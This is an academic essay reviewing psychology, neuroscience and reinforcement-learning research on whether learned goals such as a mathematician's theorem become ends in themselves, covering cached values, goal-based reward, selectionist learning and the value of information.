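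Rats will press a lever for a cue that used to come before food. This doesn't show that the cue is an end, because they may be hoping for food. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) tested this in an experiment central to Rigoli's case. Once the rats had learned that a cue preceded sugar water, the experimenters paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The rats still worked for the cue. Rigoli concludes that it had become valuable in itself and that the animals' reward function had changed.

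The result is evidence against the planner, which would not press for a cue that leads to a sickening drink. But it is consistent with a stored prediction. The illness followed the drink, not the cue, so the cue's stored value had not fallen, and an ordinary temporal-difference learner would have kept pressing too. Rigoli also explains the result by a stored value, which he calls a *cached value*. The cue acquires this value, which then enters the reward function when the animal decides what to do.

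One could object that cached values are by definition not part of a reward function. Rigoli fairly replies that this would rule out in advance any learning of the reward function. But a prediction still behaves like a prediction after it is put into the reward function. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually lose their effect on animals that keep encountering them without any innate reward, which is the pattern in the middle row of the table.

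This loss may be less complete than it looks. A conditioned response that has faded often returns when the animal meets the cue in a different chamber, or after some time has passed. Researchers have yet to study systematically whether conditioned reinforcers do the same. If they do, an animal that stops pressing may have learned only that the cue doesn't lead to reward in that chamber, and the cue would still have its value elsewhere.

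Theorems are several steps removed from food, so experiments with longer chains are more relevant to them. Rescorla (1980) taught animals that a visual cue preceded food and then, without giving food, that a tone preceded the visual cue. After he made the food less attractive, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that the visual cue was partly a means to food, while the tone had become only an end. On this evidence, the further a learned value is from its source, the less it depends on the source's current worth. However, Rescorla measured conditioned responses, which are different from working to obtain something. Researchers have yet to test whether animals would press a lever for the tone after the food became less attractive. The tone's stored value could also be out of date, for the same reason as the cue's in the lithium experiment.

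There is some evidence that the brain handles means and ends differently. Burke and colleagues (2008) damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. From their results, Rigoli concludes that an animal needs this region to seek a cue for the sake of the food, but not to seek the cue for itself.

Rigoli argues that evolution produces animals that treat means as ends because doing so saves effort. No brain can plan every move of a chess game, or of a hunt, through to the final payoff. Someone who treats money as good doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy, but she may go on collecting it when there is nothing left to buy.

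All these animals learned about lights and tones, not abstract things like theorems. Rigoli suggests that people might reach abstract ends by generalising. Someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents may conclude that respecting tradition is what matters, and then pursue it in situations where nobody ever rewarded her. In the same way, a mathematics student praised for several short proofs might come to love elegance, and later dislike a long proof of her own that everyone else admires. Rigoli says clearly that this is speculation and that no experiment has tested it.

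### Ends taken from other people

People may also acquire ends by watching others. In a 1976 study, children who had watched other children receive a visual cue followed by a reward later worked for the cue themselves. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, take this as evidence that the observers had come to value the cue in itself. Rigoli is more cautious in his later paper, because nobody made the reward worthless and then checked whether the children still wanted the cue.

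He also proposes *imitative incentive learning*, in which someone sees another person pursue a thing and adopts it as an end, even though the thing was never paired with reward. Most of the evidence has other explanations. In one study, people made choices about money for a partner and saw the partner's reaction each time; later their own choices had moved towards the partner's preferences. The partner's approval could have acted as an ordinary reward. In another, people tended to choose the symbol, out of two, that they had seen a partner choose, but perhaps they only took the partner's choice as a hint about which symbol gave the better reward.

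Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) avoided both problems. They gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct response in a task, and the discs did not affect their performance. The children then watched peers receive discs but could not see what the peers did to earn them. When the children returned to a task of their own, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the most compelling evidence so far, because the discs had never led to anything else the children valued. But three-year-olds often want what other children have. Rigoli counts social motives among the innate ones, and if a wish to join in is innate, the discs could still have been a means of satisfying it.

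Rigoli concludes that the human reward function contains acquired ends as well as innate ones. The experiments more firmly support the weaker claim that animals and people pursue learned things without planning to get innate rewards through them. It is mostly unknown whether those things keep their value after people have gone unrewarded for a long time.

Rigoli and Lennon extend the account from individuals to societies. In their theory, a change in social structure gives people new experiences of reward and punishment, which change what they value. For example, some historians think that the Black Death, by killing a third of Europe's population, gave surviving peasants more bargaining power, and that they then came to want freedom and autonomy. People also imitate the majority, which slows such changes in values. Rigoli and Lennon contrast their theory with an older one in which people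 pursue intermediate payoffs only as means. In the older theory, a hunter prefers accurate arrows because he believes they bring in more game, whereas in theirs he could come to care about accuracy itself.

They also suggest that imitation can keep a ritual or taboo going long after any reward for it has disappeared, which would be a cut link across a whole society. Yet they describe these rituals as vigorously enforced, and enforcement is a form of punishment, so the rituals may now be linked to avoiding punishment instead. A ritual that people keep up alone, when nobody would find out if they stopped, would be better evidence of a cut link.

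### An agent that keeps its caregiver's rewards

A learned value can last indefinitely without reward only if something stops it decaying. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an artificial agent with such a mechanism. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 and turning carries no penalty, so a route with five forward steps yields $0.4-0.225=0.175$, ignoring discounting. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. The same route then yields $-0.225$, so an agent maximises its reward by never stepping forward again. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned this, and its success rate fell to zero.

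Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second agent an additional neural network. While the caregiver was present, the agent stored the rewards it received, and the network learned to predict them from the state and the action. The agent then learned from the total

$$U=R_e+P\,R_s+(1-P)\,R_i,$$

where $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ the caregiver's reward, $R_i$ the network's prediction of it, and $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this agent went on reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

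The network predicts only the reward for the present step, not the sum of future rewards, so the agent can use it to learn new behaviour. Agents that had trained with one obstacle kept learning from the network alone in grids with five. They did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent whenever a second agent reached the green square. The second agent could reach it only if the first moved a boulder out of its way, and the first kept helping after the caregiver was gone.

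This agent passes the severed-link test in its behaviour, but only because of a design decision. The network trains on rewards from when the caregiver was present, so the agent never treats an unrewarded visit to the green square as evidence that the square is worthless. If the network had kept training after the caregiver left, with every visit counting as a zero, its predictions would have decayed as a value function's do. The experiment therefore describes one way a learned means could become a lasting end, but it doesn't show that human brains work this way. Rigoli cites research finding that people form most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. A reward model that stops updating would explain this, but so would people living their whole lives among others who share their values.

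The agent may come to value something the caregiver didn't intend. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go round in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. The agent's internal reward went up while it reached the green square less often. They also point out that a caregiver might naturally reward the agent when it moves the boulder, and the agent would then learn to value moving boulders. Similarly, a student whose teacher praises every generalisation could come to generalise for its own sake, though the teacher only wanted better proofs.

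### Goals without expected pleasure

According to the hedonic version of the reduction thesis, people adopt an end because they expect to enjoy it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disputes this in *Liking versus Wanting*, arguing that people often form new non-instrumental goals without anticipating anything good from them. The paper is an unpublished draft that overlaps with a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge.

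Carruthers starts from Berridge's research on separate brain networks for enjoying things and for being motivated to get them. When experimenters stimulate one area of a rat's brain, it licks its lips more over its food but doesn't eat more. When they stimulate another, it eats more and works harder for food with no sign of greater pleasure. Some long-term addicts likewise go to great lengths for a drug they don't expect to enjoy. Carruthers gives a milder example from his own life, in which he plays another game of solitaire after deciding to stop, even though he is bored with the game and quite willing to go back to work.

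Carruthers concludes that the addict has a real goal, a state more like an intention than a feeling. The addict's behavior is too flexible to be a habit, which is a fixed response to a cue. He makes elaborate plans and will snort a drug he normally injects. In Carruthers's account, such goals can be acquired in two ways. A person can imagine several outcomes and choose the one that feels best, or a cue that signals a way to get something previously rewarding can create the goal directly from a stored value. As evidence for the second way, he cites rats that keep pulling a chain for food after their physical state has changed so that the food would now disgust them. If they had imagined eating it, as a person would, they should have stopped at once.

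The argument works well against the claim that people always choose by anticipated pleasure. It is less useful for showing that learned ends can become independent of core reward, because Carruthers accepts that such goals may always depend on earlier reward learning, and the rats stop once they have tasted the food again. The mathematician also differs from the addict in thinking that her theorem is worth having.

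Carruthers finds further support in an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2007), in which people judged a word by its meaning or by its syllables, depending on which shape they saw. Flashing the other task's shape too briefly for them to notice made them slower and less accurate. Carruthers takes this to mean that the hidden shape gave them a goal without any expected pleasure. But the experimenters had already taught them both tasks, so the shape may only have reactivated a goal they already had, and they may have cared about that goal only as a means to being cooperative participants. Experiments in which people adopt arbitrary goals at will are a better test of whether a goal can be rewarding in itself.

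### A drug that feels like a proof

Suppose someone offers the mathematician a drug that will give her the feeling of having proved her theorem and a false memory of the proof. The feeling will last for life, and nobody will ever tell her the truth. She will stop working on the theorem because she will believe she has finished it. Many mathematicians would probably refuse the drug.

Suppose she gives herself a one-in-ten chance of proving the theorem by her own work. Let the feeling of success be worth 1 to her and a real proof an additional $b$. The drug gives her 1 for certain. Refusing it gives her an expected $0.1\times(1+b)$, which is greater than 1 only if $b$ is more than 9. If she wanted only the feeling, $b$ would be 0 and she ought to take the drug. So if she understands the offer and still refuses, she wants more than the feeling.

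Her refusal doesn't show that she values the theorem, however. She may simply hate being deceived. If that lowers the drug's worth to her by $d$, she refuses whenever

$$0.1\times(1+b)>1-d,$$

and with $d=1$ this holds even when $b=0$. She would then turn down a drug that gave her false memories of a lovely garden for the same reason. A dislike of deception is still a concern about how things really are, since the drug guarantees that she will never feel deceived. It counts against hedonism, but it doesn't make the theorem an end.

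Other offers can narrow down what she wants. Suppose someone will secretly give her a correct proof and let her take the credit. If she accepts, doing the work herself mattered less to her than having the answer or the admiration. Suppose instead that a colleague proves the theorem first. If she is delighted, she wanted it proved. If she is devastated, she probably wanted to be the one to prove it. Finally, suppose she can prove it herself, but only if she feels no satisfaction and nobody ever learns of it. This offer matters most, because refusing the drug shows only that the feeling is not enough for her. She might still want a pleasure that she can get only from a real proof. If she accepts this offer, she doesn't need that pleasure either.

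Defenders of the reduction thesis have a good explanation of why she refuses the drug. Like someone who has never tried heroin and doesn't want to, she judges the offer by the values she has learned from experience so far. She could therefore turn the drug down even if her brain learned everything from core reward. This explanation is probably right, but defenders who give it concede the point about content. If reward learning produces someone who ranks a real proof above the feeling of one, it produces people who aim at something other than the reward they learned from.

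The defender can instead deny that the drug delivers the core reward. If the core consists of satisfying curiosity and winning admiration, a false memory does neither. A better comparison would be a drug that helped her solve another, equally important problem and win her colleagues' real admiration. The defender predicts that she would take it and give up the theorem, which would make the theorem replaceable, as a means should be. Some mathematicians surely would take it. The defender would find it much harder to explain a mathematician who refused because she wanted to know whether this particular theorem was true.

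Neither reply requires the defender to say that she secretly wants the feeling, and neither shows what sustains her interest. Refusing the drug takes a minute, but a stored value takes many unrewarded trials to decay. So she could sincerely refuse today and still no longer care about the theorem a few years from now if mathematics stopped rewarding her altogether.

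## Goals as a source of reward

On the *goal-based view*, reaching a goal that a person has adopted is itself rewarding. A lemma that brings a mathematician closer to a proof produces a reward signal because she is trying to find the proof, whether or not proofs have ever led to anything else she wanted. She could therefore find progress on a new conjecture rewarding within hours of adopting it as a goal, whereas a conditioned reinforcer must first be paired with other rewards. Her interest in a theorem also needn't fade when praise, pay and comfort stop, as it eventually should if those rewards had taught her to care about it.

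Marathon runners seem to fit this view. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) points out that runners' satisfaction after a race depends on the time they had set out to run, so the same finishing time can please one runner and disappoint another. Whether the view refutes the reduction thesis depends on why people adopt the goals they do, and its supporters have found that question hard to answer.

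### The reward paradox

A program that learns to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives every change in its score through a dedicated channel. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), observe that animals have no such channel. An animal senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace in the same way it senses everything else, and has to work out for itself what each is worth. They call this problem the *reward paradox*. Reinforcement learning explains how rewards shape behaviour, but not where an animal's rewards come from.

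The usual view is that the rule that turns sensations into reward evolved. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it explains other sources of reward. Hunger makes a hamburger worth more, and the rule can take hunger as an input. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it seems odd to treat a moral conviction as another input, part of the environment in which the brain makes decisions.

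A reward function can take a conviction as an input, just as it can take hunger. Evolution could not have listed every conviction in advance, so an innate rule would have to leave the goal unspecified, as in "reward progress towards whatever goal is active", and experience would supply the goal. Such a rule could stay the same for life while the things it rewarded kept changing. The goal-based view is therefore compatible with a static reward function, provided that the current goal is one of the inputs. It conflicts more directly with the reduction thesis.

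Molinaro and Collins think it is difficult to reconcile the variety of things people find rewarding, from Sudoku to footraces, with the slow pace of evolution. By contrast, Ainslie (2024) argues in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* that because natural selection is slow, patterns of reward must underlie people's goals. He also considers the reward process more plastic than most researchers recognise, so he doesn't limit rewards to a short innate list. He thinks the mathematician has her goal because of how it rewards her, whereas on the goal-based view it rewards her because it is her goal.

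### Set points for theorems

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people form new set points as they learn, for things like professional status or moral worth, and that the brain treats these much as it treats the set points for food and water. As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward is the fall in distance from the set points, but these are not limited to bodily needs. Suppose the mathematician's theorem requires five lemmas and each counts for one unit of distance. Proving the first takes her from 5 to 4, a reward of +1. If she finds a mistake in the proof the next day, she goes back to 5 and the reward is −1.

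Once she has all five, the distance is 0 and the reward stops. Unlike hunger, which returns by evening, a theorem stays proved, so she needs another goal to get more of this reward. The formula is much better at explaining why someone wants to finish a proof than why they are still glad of the theorem thirty years later.

The proposal is attractive partly because it saves effort. A school student who chose a career by comparing rewards would have to imagine an impossible number of futures. In Juechems and Summerfield's account, she first decides to become a lawyer, though they don't explain how she picks law, and then takes steps towards that goal, such as studying for her exams instead of going out.

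Some behaviour looks like steering towards a set point. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay well. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people built virtual zoos by choosing among offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended on both the size of the offers and which animal was in short supply. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice evened up the two numbers, regardless of the total.

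But the pay rule gave everyone a financial reason to keep the numbers of the two animals even. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, partly because both animals were eventually converted into money. They also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as eating more dessert when full.

### Points and the satisfaction of choosing well

A dollar feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. In learning experiments, this effect can lead people to choose the worse option. In a study of 800 people by Bavard and colleagues, one symbol paid 2.5 points on average and another paid 0.75. Participants chose the higher-paying symbol only 42% of the time, because they had first seen it paired with a better symbol and had first seen the other paired with a worse one.

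The standard explanation is *range adaptation*, in which the brain rescales each outcome between the worst and the best available in its context. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people instead get an extra reward for reaching a goal, here the goal of picking the best option on offer. Their model learns from a mixture,

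$$\tilde r=\omega g+(1-\omega)r,$$

where $r$ is the number of points on a scale from 0 to 1, $g$ is 1 if the choice was the best available and 0 if it wasn't, and $\omega$ is the weight of the goal.

They designed an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, and registered their predictions in advance. Fifty people recruited online learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, one symbol gave about 14 points, one about 50 and one about 86. The three symbols in each set appeared together 20 times. In set A, the middle symbol also appeared 20 times with only the low symbol, which made it the better choice. In set B, it also appeared 20 times with only the high symbol, which made it the worse choice. After every choice, participants saw how many points each available symbol was worth.

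Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, $(50-14)/(86-14)=0.5$. In the goal model, A's middle symbol is the best choice in half of its 40 appearances and B's never is. With the average weight that Molinaro and Collins estimated, $\omega=0.46$, the values come out at

$$0.46\times 0.5+0.54\times 0.5=0.50\quad\text{for A},\qquad 0.54\times 0.5=0.27\quad\text{for B}.$$

When participants later had to choose between these two symbols, they chose A's 76% of the time. They also estimated that A's symbol was worth about 56 points and B's about 39, although both gave 50. The result was replicated in a second sample of 55 students and in a control experiment with 50 people. Across the original participants, the average probability that the goal model produced a person's choices was 0.83, compared with 0.09 for range adaptation.

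Older data are less decisive. Molinaro and Collins refitted three published data sets with a total of 935 participants and found average weights between 0.46 and 0.56. Range adaptation did slightly better in one set, which had 60 participants. The weight was higher when the experimenters made it easier for participants to see whether they had chosen well, for example by showing the rejected option's outcome (0.60 versus 0.53).

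A weight of about one half doesn't establish that half of human reward comes from goals. Online participants in the new experiment received $6 for their time and were told only that their points would be recorded. The points couldn't be exchanged for anything, so the "external" half of the mixture was also a number that people cared about because of the task. The model also assumes that reaching the goal is worth exactly as much as the maximum number of points. And an innate pleasure in doing better than the alternative would produce the same choices. The experiment is good evidence that people value something in addition to the points, but it doesn't show whether that added value came from adopting a goal.

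### Learning from an arbitrary picture

People have collected scores and marks since childhood, so points could have become conditioned reinforcers. McDougle and colleagues instead used abstract images as feedback, which were too new to have become conditioned reinforcers. Before each trial, participants learned which of two unfamiliar images would mean success on that trial. They could learn from these images immediately, and reward circuits deep in the brain were involved.

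Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, examined the downsides of this flexibility. Their participants learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct key produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two fractal images, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal". A correct key then produced the goal image, and a wrong key produced the nongoal image. Each block had 72 trials, 12 for each picture.

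In the first experiment, with 54 participants after exclusions, the goal blocks used one, two, three or four pairs of fractals. Learning got worse as the number of pairs rose, even though the screen always showed which single pair mattered on that trial. Even with one pair, people learned less well than they did from points, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. They recognised goal images about as reliably as "+1", so they had no trouble telling success from failure.

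Molinaro and Collins explain this by *working memory*, the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. A new goal supplies a reward function immediately, but the person has to hold it in mind, which leaves less capacity for learning which key to press, and more goals take up more of that capacity.

Goals that follow a simple rule should then be less demanding, and a second experiment with 51 people tested this. Each block had eight geometric figures that differed in shape, colour and filling. In the easy blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In the hard blocks, the goals could be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle, so no single feature identified them. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals and repetitions. People learned better in the easy blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage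 points. They also made fewer mistakes in recognising goals in those blocks, but the learning advantage remained after Molinaro and Collins accounted for those mistakes.

Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a reward function into a short rule, which can move into long-term memory and free up working memory. In the second experiment, people took 422 milliseconds to respond to a goal in the first goal blocks and 316 milliseconds in later blocks that reused the same figures. Response times fell faster in the easy blocks. People who recognised goals faster in one condition than in another also learned better in that condition. This is a correlation, and Molinaro and Collins concede that better learning could cause faster recognition by making success less surprising. They also leave open how compression works from one trial to the next.

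For the mathematician, a compressed reward function would be a rule of thumb for what counts as success. At first she might judge each result by whether it explains something, is new and would help anyone else. With practice she could shrink this to "a good journal accepts it", which takes no effort to apply but leaves out most of what she cared about. Molinaro and Collins mention the philosophical idea of *value capture*, in which people drift towards simple measures and neglect the richer values behind them. Nobody has tested whether compression in their task produces errors of this kind.

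Another experiment kept the goal images the same throughout. People at first learned less well from the images than from points, but eventually learned about as efficiently from them. They also began with no preference for the goal images over the others, but developed one that grew stronger. The images seem to have been changing from a means into an end. Testing this would require telling participants that the images no longer signified anything and checking whether participants still liked them a month later.

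### What the participants may have wanted

The picture experiments rule out a crude form of the reduction thesis, which holds that a thing can reward someone only after it has preceded some other reward. They don't rule out a more careful form. The participants in the 2026 study were undergraduates who took part for course credit, and most had spent their lives among people who approved when they followed instructions and got answers right. For them, "correct" may have become a powerful conditioned reinforcer by the age of twenty. A student can learn from a label that a new fractal means "correct", and the fractal then has value for her because of what she knows.

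A sense of competence could also be the underlying reward. Rolls's list of primary reinforcers suggests that enjoying one's own success might be innate. If it is, the fractal is a sign of that success and the goal is a means to it. Experimenters could reduce the other motives by giving the credit in advance, keeping no record of the answers and letting people leave whenever they liked. The sense of competence would be much harder to remove, because people can be good at any task they can learn.

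It's also doubtful that anyone in these experiments wanted the fractal itself. If the computer had shown the goal image on every trial, whatever key the student pressed, she would presumably have been bored, since she wanted to produce the image by choosing correctly. The experiments show that an adopted goal can supply a reward signal within seconds, but they provide little evidence about whether someone comes to value the goal's content apart from her own success.

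### The regress

If progress towards any adopted goal is rewarding, the mathematician could get reward every morning by adopting the goal of proving that 2 + 2 = 4. The set-point formula doesn't rule this out. When she takes up the five-lemma theorem, her distance from her goal rises from 0 to 5. If her brain counts that rise, she gets a reward of −5 for adopting the goal, and finishing the proof only brings her total back to zero. If her brain ignores the rise, she gets 5 for finishing, but she could get as much from five trivial goals. In both cases, something other than progress has to make the theorem a better goal than the sum.

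In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent picks goals for the reward they will bring. Juechems and Summerfield recognize that this explanation would be circular for them, because they define reward as progress towards a goal. They suggest that simple needs give rise to simple goals, that achieving these requires more complex goals, and that people take many goals from friends and advertising. They admit they don't know how people compute goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins also acknowledge the circularity, and think it could help explain habits and addiction. They trace some goals back to innate set points. For example, someone may decide to become a doctor partly for the salary and the comforts it pays for. If every goal could be traced to a set point in this way, the goal-based view would be a version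 of the reduction thesis.

The difficulty does not depend on any one formula. People seem to learn final goals, which they pursue for their own sake. But learning needs a standard by which some changes count as improvements, and a final goal was supposed to be that standard. If the mathematician learned to have the theorem as a final goal, an earlier standard must have favoured the change, and it may seem that she really pursues that earlier standard. If no standard favoured the change, she acquired the goal without learning it.

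The regress gives no reason to think that acquired goals are means. Inferring that they are confuses a goal's cause with its content, as in the case of the chess player and her late bedtimes. The regress does seem to show that people can't have learned all their standards, since learning the first one would have required a standard already in place. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to do without any fixed criterion.

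### Variation without a target

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question the premise that learning needs a target. They distinguish two kinds of learning. In *instructional* learning, an error signal guides the learner towards an objective. Hamidi compared this in a talk to a smart mattress that moulds itself to the sleeper, according to Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)*. In *selectionist* learning, a system produces many variants without regard to which will be useful, and some persist.

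The immune system learns in this way. It shuffles pieces of DNA partly at random to make an enormous variety of antibodies, and some of them fit substances that neither the body nor its ancestors ever encountered. Cells that make a fitting antibody then multiply. Hamidi and Deacon think brains may do something similar within a lifetime. They cite a simulation by Czégel and colleagues (2021) in which small networks copy patterns of activity to their neighbours with variations, and patterns that solve a problem better spread further. They suggest the patterns could stand for reward functions as well as solutions. The mathematician's brain might then produce dozens of candidate goals, such as proving a theorem, classifying a set of objects or learning the cello, and a few would last.

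This explains how a new goal could arise without anything aiming at it, but not yet why some goals last. In the simulation, patterns spread according to how well they solved a problem the researchers had chosen, and an antibody has to fit the substance it binds to. In both cases variation is blind, but the criterion for selection comes from outside the variants.

Hamidi and Deacon have a better answer than this suggests, because their criterion can be a threshold instead of a quantity to maximise. Suppose the mathematician needs 3 units of food a week. Farming would bring her 9, number theory (through a salary) 4, and staring at the wall 1. A process that maximises food would keep only farming, while one that requires only 3 units would keep both farming and number theory, without ranking them. Survival then explains why she doesn't stare at the wall all day, but not why she proves theorems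 instead of farming. Proving theorems only has to leave her with enough to eat, which is a much weaker condition than being a means to eating.

But the threshold itself is still fixed. At the talk, David Abel, who helped write *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, asked Hamidi where it comes from. Hamidi agreed that his explanation relied on evolution. He defended this by saying that evolution works through specific mechanisms that one can study, whereas most people in the field who invoke evolution don't go into those mechanisms.

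Hamidi and Deacon trace the origin of reward further back. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, homeostatic theories derive it from set points, and set points come from evolution. They argue that evolution can't be the ultimate source because it presupposes organisms that already survive and copy themselves. They trace reward instead to thermodynamics, using a hypothetical chemical system made of two processes. One builds up molecules that speed up each other's production, and the other assembles a container around them. Either process alone would use up its materials and stop, but together each maintains the conditions the other needs. Such a system can succeed or fail at keeping itself going, without a designer deciding what counts as success. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they haven't shown how anything like it would start an evolutionary process in a brain, and that their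 account of this minimal kind of agency falls well short of a theory of human agents.

So they still have a fixed criterion, but in a different place. They call self-persistence the terminal goal of living things and the body's drives instrumental to it. This resembles the reduction thesis with survival in place of pleasure, except that the test uses thresholds, so many goals can pass it without serving survival. But a mathematician who ruins her health for a proof fails the test, and that hardly shows that she didn't value the proof for its own sake.

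A bolder version would drop the organism's survival and say only that some patterns in the brain last longer than others. It would need no standard, so the regress would stop, but a pattern can last without being something a person values. A tune can go round her head all week without her valuing it, and a compulsion to check the stove can last for years and direct her behaviour as firmly as any theorem does. The theorem differs from the compulsion at least partly in that she thinks the theorem is worth the trouble. That judgement is itself a standard, and *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes room for one by treating reward signals as evidence of value. Selection among patterns might explain how she came to judge as she does, but it gives her no way to tell whether the judgement is a good one.

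## Curiosity and the worth of information

A theorem may be valuable because knowing it would help someone make a better choice. Decision theorists can measure this kind of value exactly, but it makes the theorem valuable only as a means. People also want answers that won't help them choose anything. If that wish is innate, curiosity is a core reward. It is less clear whether innate curiosity would explain why a mathematician cares about one theorem and ignores many others.

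### What an answer is worth to a builder

Suppose a builder must choose between two bridge designs. Design A is worth +10 to her if a certain mathematical conjecture holds and −20 if it doesn't. Design B is worth +3 in either case. She gives the conjecture a probability of 0.6, so the expected value of A is $0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-20)=-2$. She therefore picks B, which is worth 3.

Now suppose she can find out first whether the conjecture holds. If it does, she builds A and gets 10. If it doesn't, she builds B and gets 3. Before she hears the answer, this is worth $0.6\times 10+0.4\times 3=7.2$ to her. A proof or disproof is therefore worth $7.2-3=4.2$, and she should pay up to that much for it. In general, the *value of information* about an unknown fact $s$ is

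$$\mathrm{VOI}=E_s\big[\max_a U(a,s)\big]-\max_a E_s\big[U(a,s)\big],$$

where $U(a,s)$ is the utility of action $a$ when the fact is $s$. The first term describes someone who learns the fact and then chooses, and the second someone who has to choose without knowing it. By the same rule, it makes sense to pay a clairvoyant $100 for a stock-market forecast only if the forecast should earn you more than $100, an example from Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*.

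How much the answer is worth depends on more than the builder's uncertainty. It is worth most, about 5.4, at a probability of roughly 0.77, where the two designs look equally good. It is worth 3.5 at 0.5, where she is least sure, and only 2.3 at 0.9, where she would build A anyway.

If design B had a payoff of 12, she would build it whatever she learned about the conjecture, so the answer would be worth nothing. Similarly, a theorem in pure number theory may never change anyone's decision. Its value of information would then be exactly zero, however deep the theorem is.

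### Uses nobody has thought of yet

One reply is that nobody knows which theorems will be useful. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries, and now it protects bank transfers. So we should give each theorem some chance of mattering later. If a theorem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 4,200 to somebody, its expected value is 4.2, the same as the builder's answer.

This shows that a score of zero is usually too low, but nobody has good grounds for saying one in a thousand rather than one in a million, which would bring the value down to 0.0042. An estimate this loose can justify work on almost any theorem, so it gives the mathematician little help in choosing one. Most of the benefits would go to strangers, perhaps after her death, so they can motivate her only if she cares about strangers.

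### Knowledge as a tool for goals

*In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) argues that the standard measure is too narrow, because knowledge does more for people than improve their decisions. It can be a tool, like the combination to a safe. It can also support a goal, since a mathematician who stops believing that a proof is possible will probably abandon the project. Finally, it can fulfil a goal, because on Castelfranchi's account, achieving a goal just means believing you have achieved it.

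Taken literally, this last claim implies that a drug could achieve the mathematician's goal by giving her a false memory of her proof. Castelfranchi distinguishes between how useful knowledge seems to someone and how useful it is, but he would need a similar distinction between seeming to achieve a goal and achieving it.

In his theory, the value of a piece of knowledge depends on the importance of the goals it serves and on how much it contributes to them. It is worth less if something else would serve those goals as well. Its value can also change as work progresses. Suppose a theorem is worth 10 to a mathematician and requires five lemmas. At the start, no single lemma is enough, and we might credit each with 2. Once she has four, getting the fifth is worth the full 10.

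Knowledge can also have *potential value*, for goals the person doesn't have yet. Castelfranchi compares it to money, which serves so many purposes that people come to want it for its own sake, and he accepts that the same has happened with knowledge. He still calls its *function* instrumental, but by function he means an effect that explains why a trait exists, whereas a goal is something a person represents and tries to bring about. So the mathematician's goal can simply be to know whether the theorem is true, even if people have such goals because knowledge has generally been useful. Castelfranchi also thinks people keep generating new goals, so knowledge could be a means to one of these without being a means to any innate reward.

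In his view, pleasure is a signal for learning, not the usual goal of action. It gives a value to a state that someone has reached, which lets her rank that state against others, and marks it as worth pursuing in future. She then pursues the state itself. For example, a student who is delighted by a short proof she stumbles on may start looking for short proofs, whereas only a true hedonist would be looking for the delight. This plausibly explains how pleasure could shape her aims without becoming one of them, but it leaves open whether she would keep looking if short proofs never pleased her again.

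### Paying for answers that change nothing

People who valued knowledge only as a tool would not pay for information they couldn't use. Bennett and colleagues tested this with 80 people in two experiments. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing, and they could not influence the result. While they waited for it, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose cards whose majority colour revealed the result, or cards that revealed nothing about it. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win.

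In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. If the four prices came up equally often, someone who always bought the information would have given up about 11%. People bought less as the price rose, but even at 5 cents they bought at a rate significantly above zero. This is weak evidence, because a few careless key presses would be enough to produce it. Stronger evidence is that a model with a penalty for prolonged uncertainty described 37 of the 40 people better than a model that counted only money. People's interest in the informative cards also stayed roughly constant throughout the session, so they weren't just trying the cards out. *When knowledge hurts*, a 2023 study, found that people will even accept pain in exchange for information they can't use.

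*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 565 people and a similar one with four monkeys. Each offer would pay one of four amounts, and some offers came with an early cue that revealed the amount. People chose the offers with the cue 69% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 1 cent for the cue, or 17% of the expected reward. One of the monkeys gave up 16% of its expected juice.

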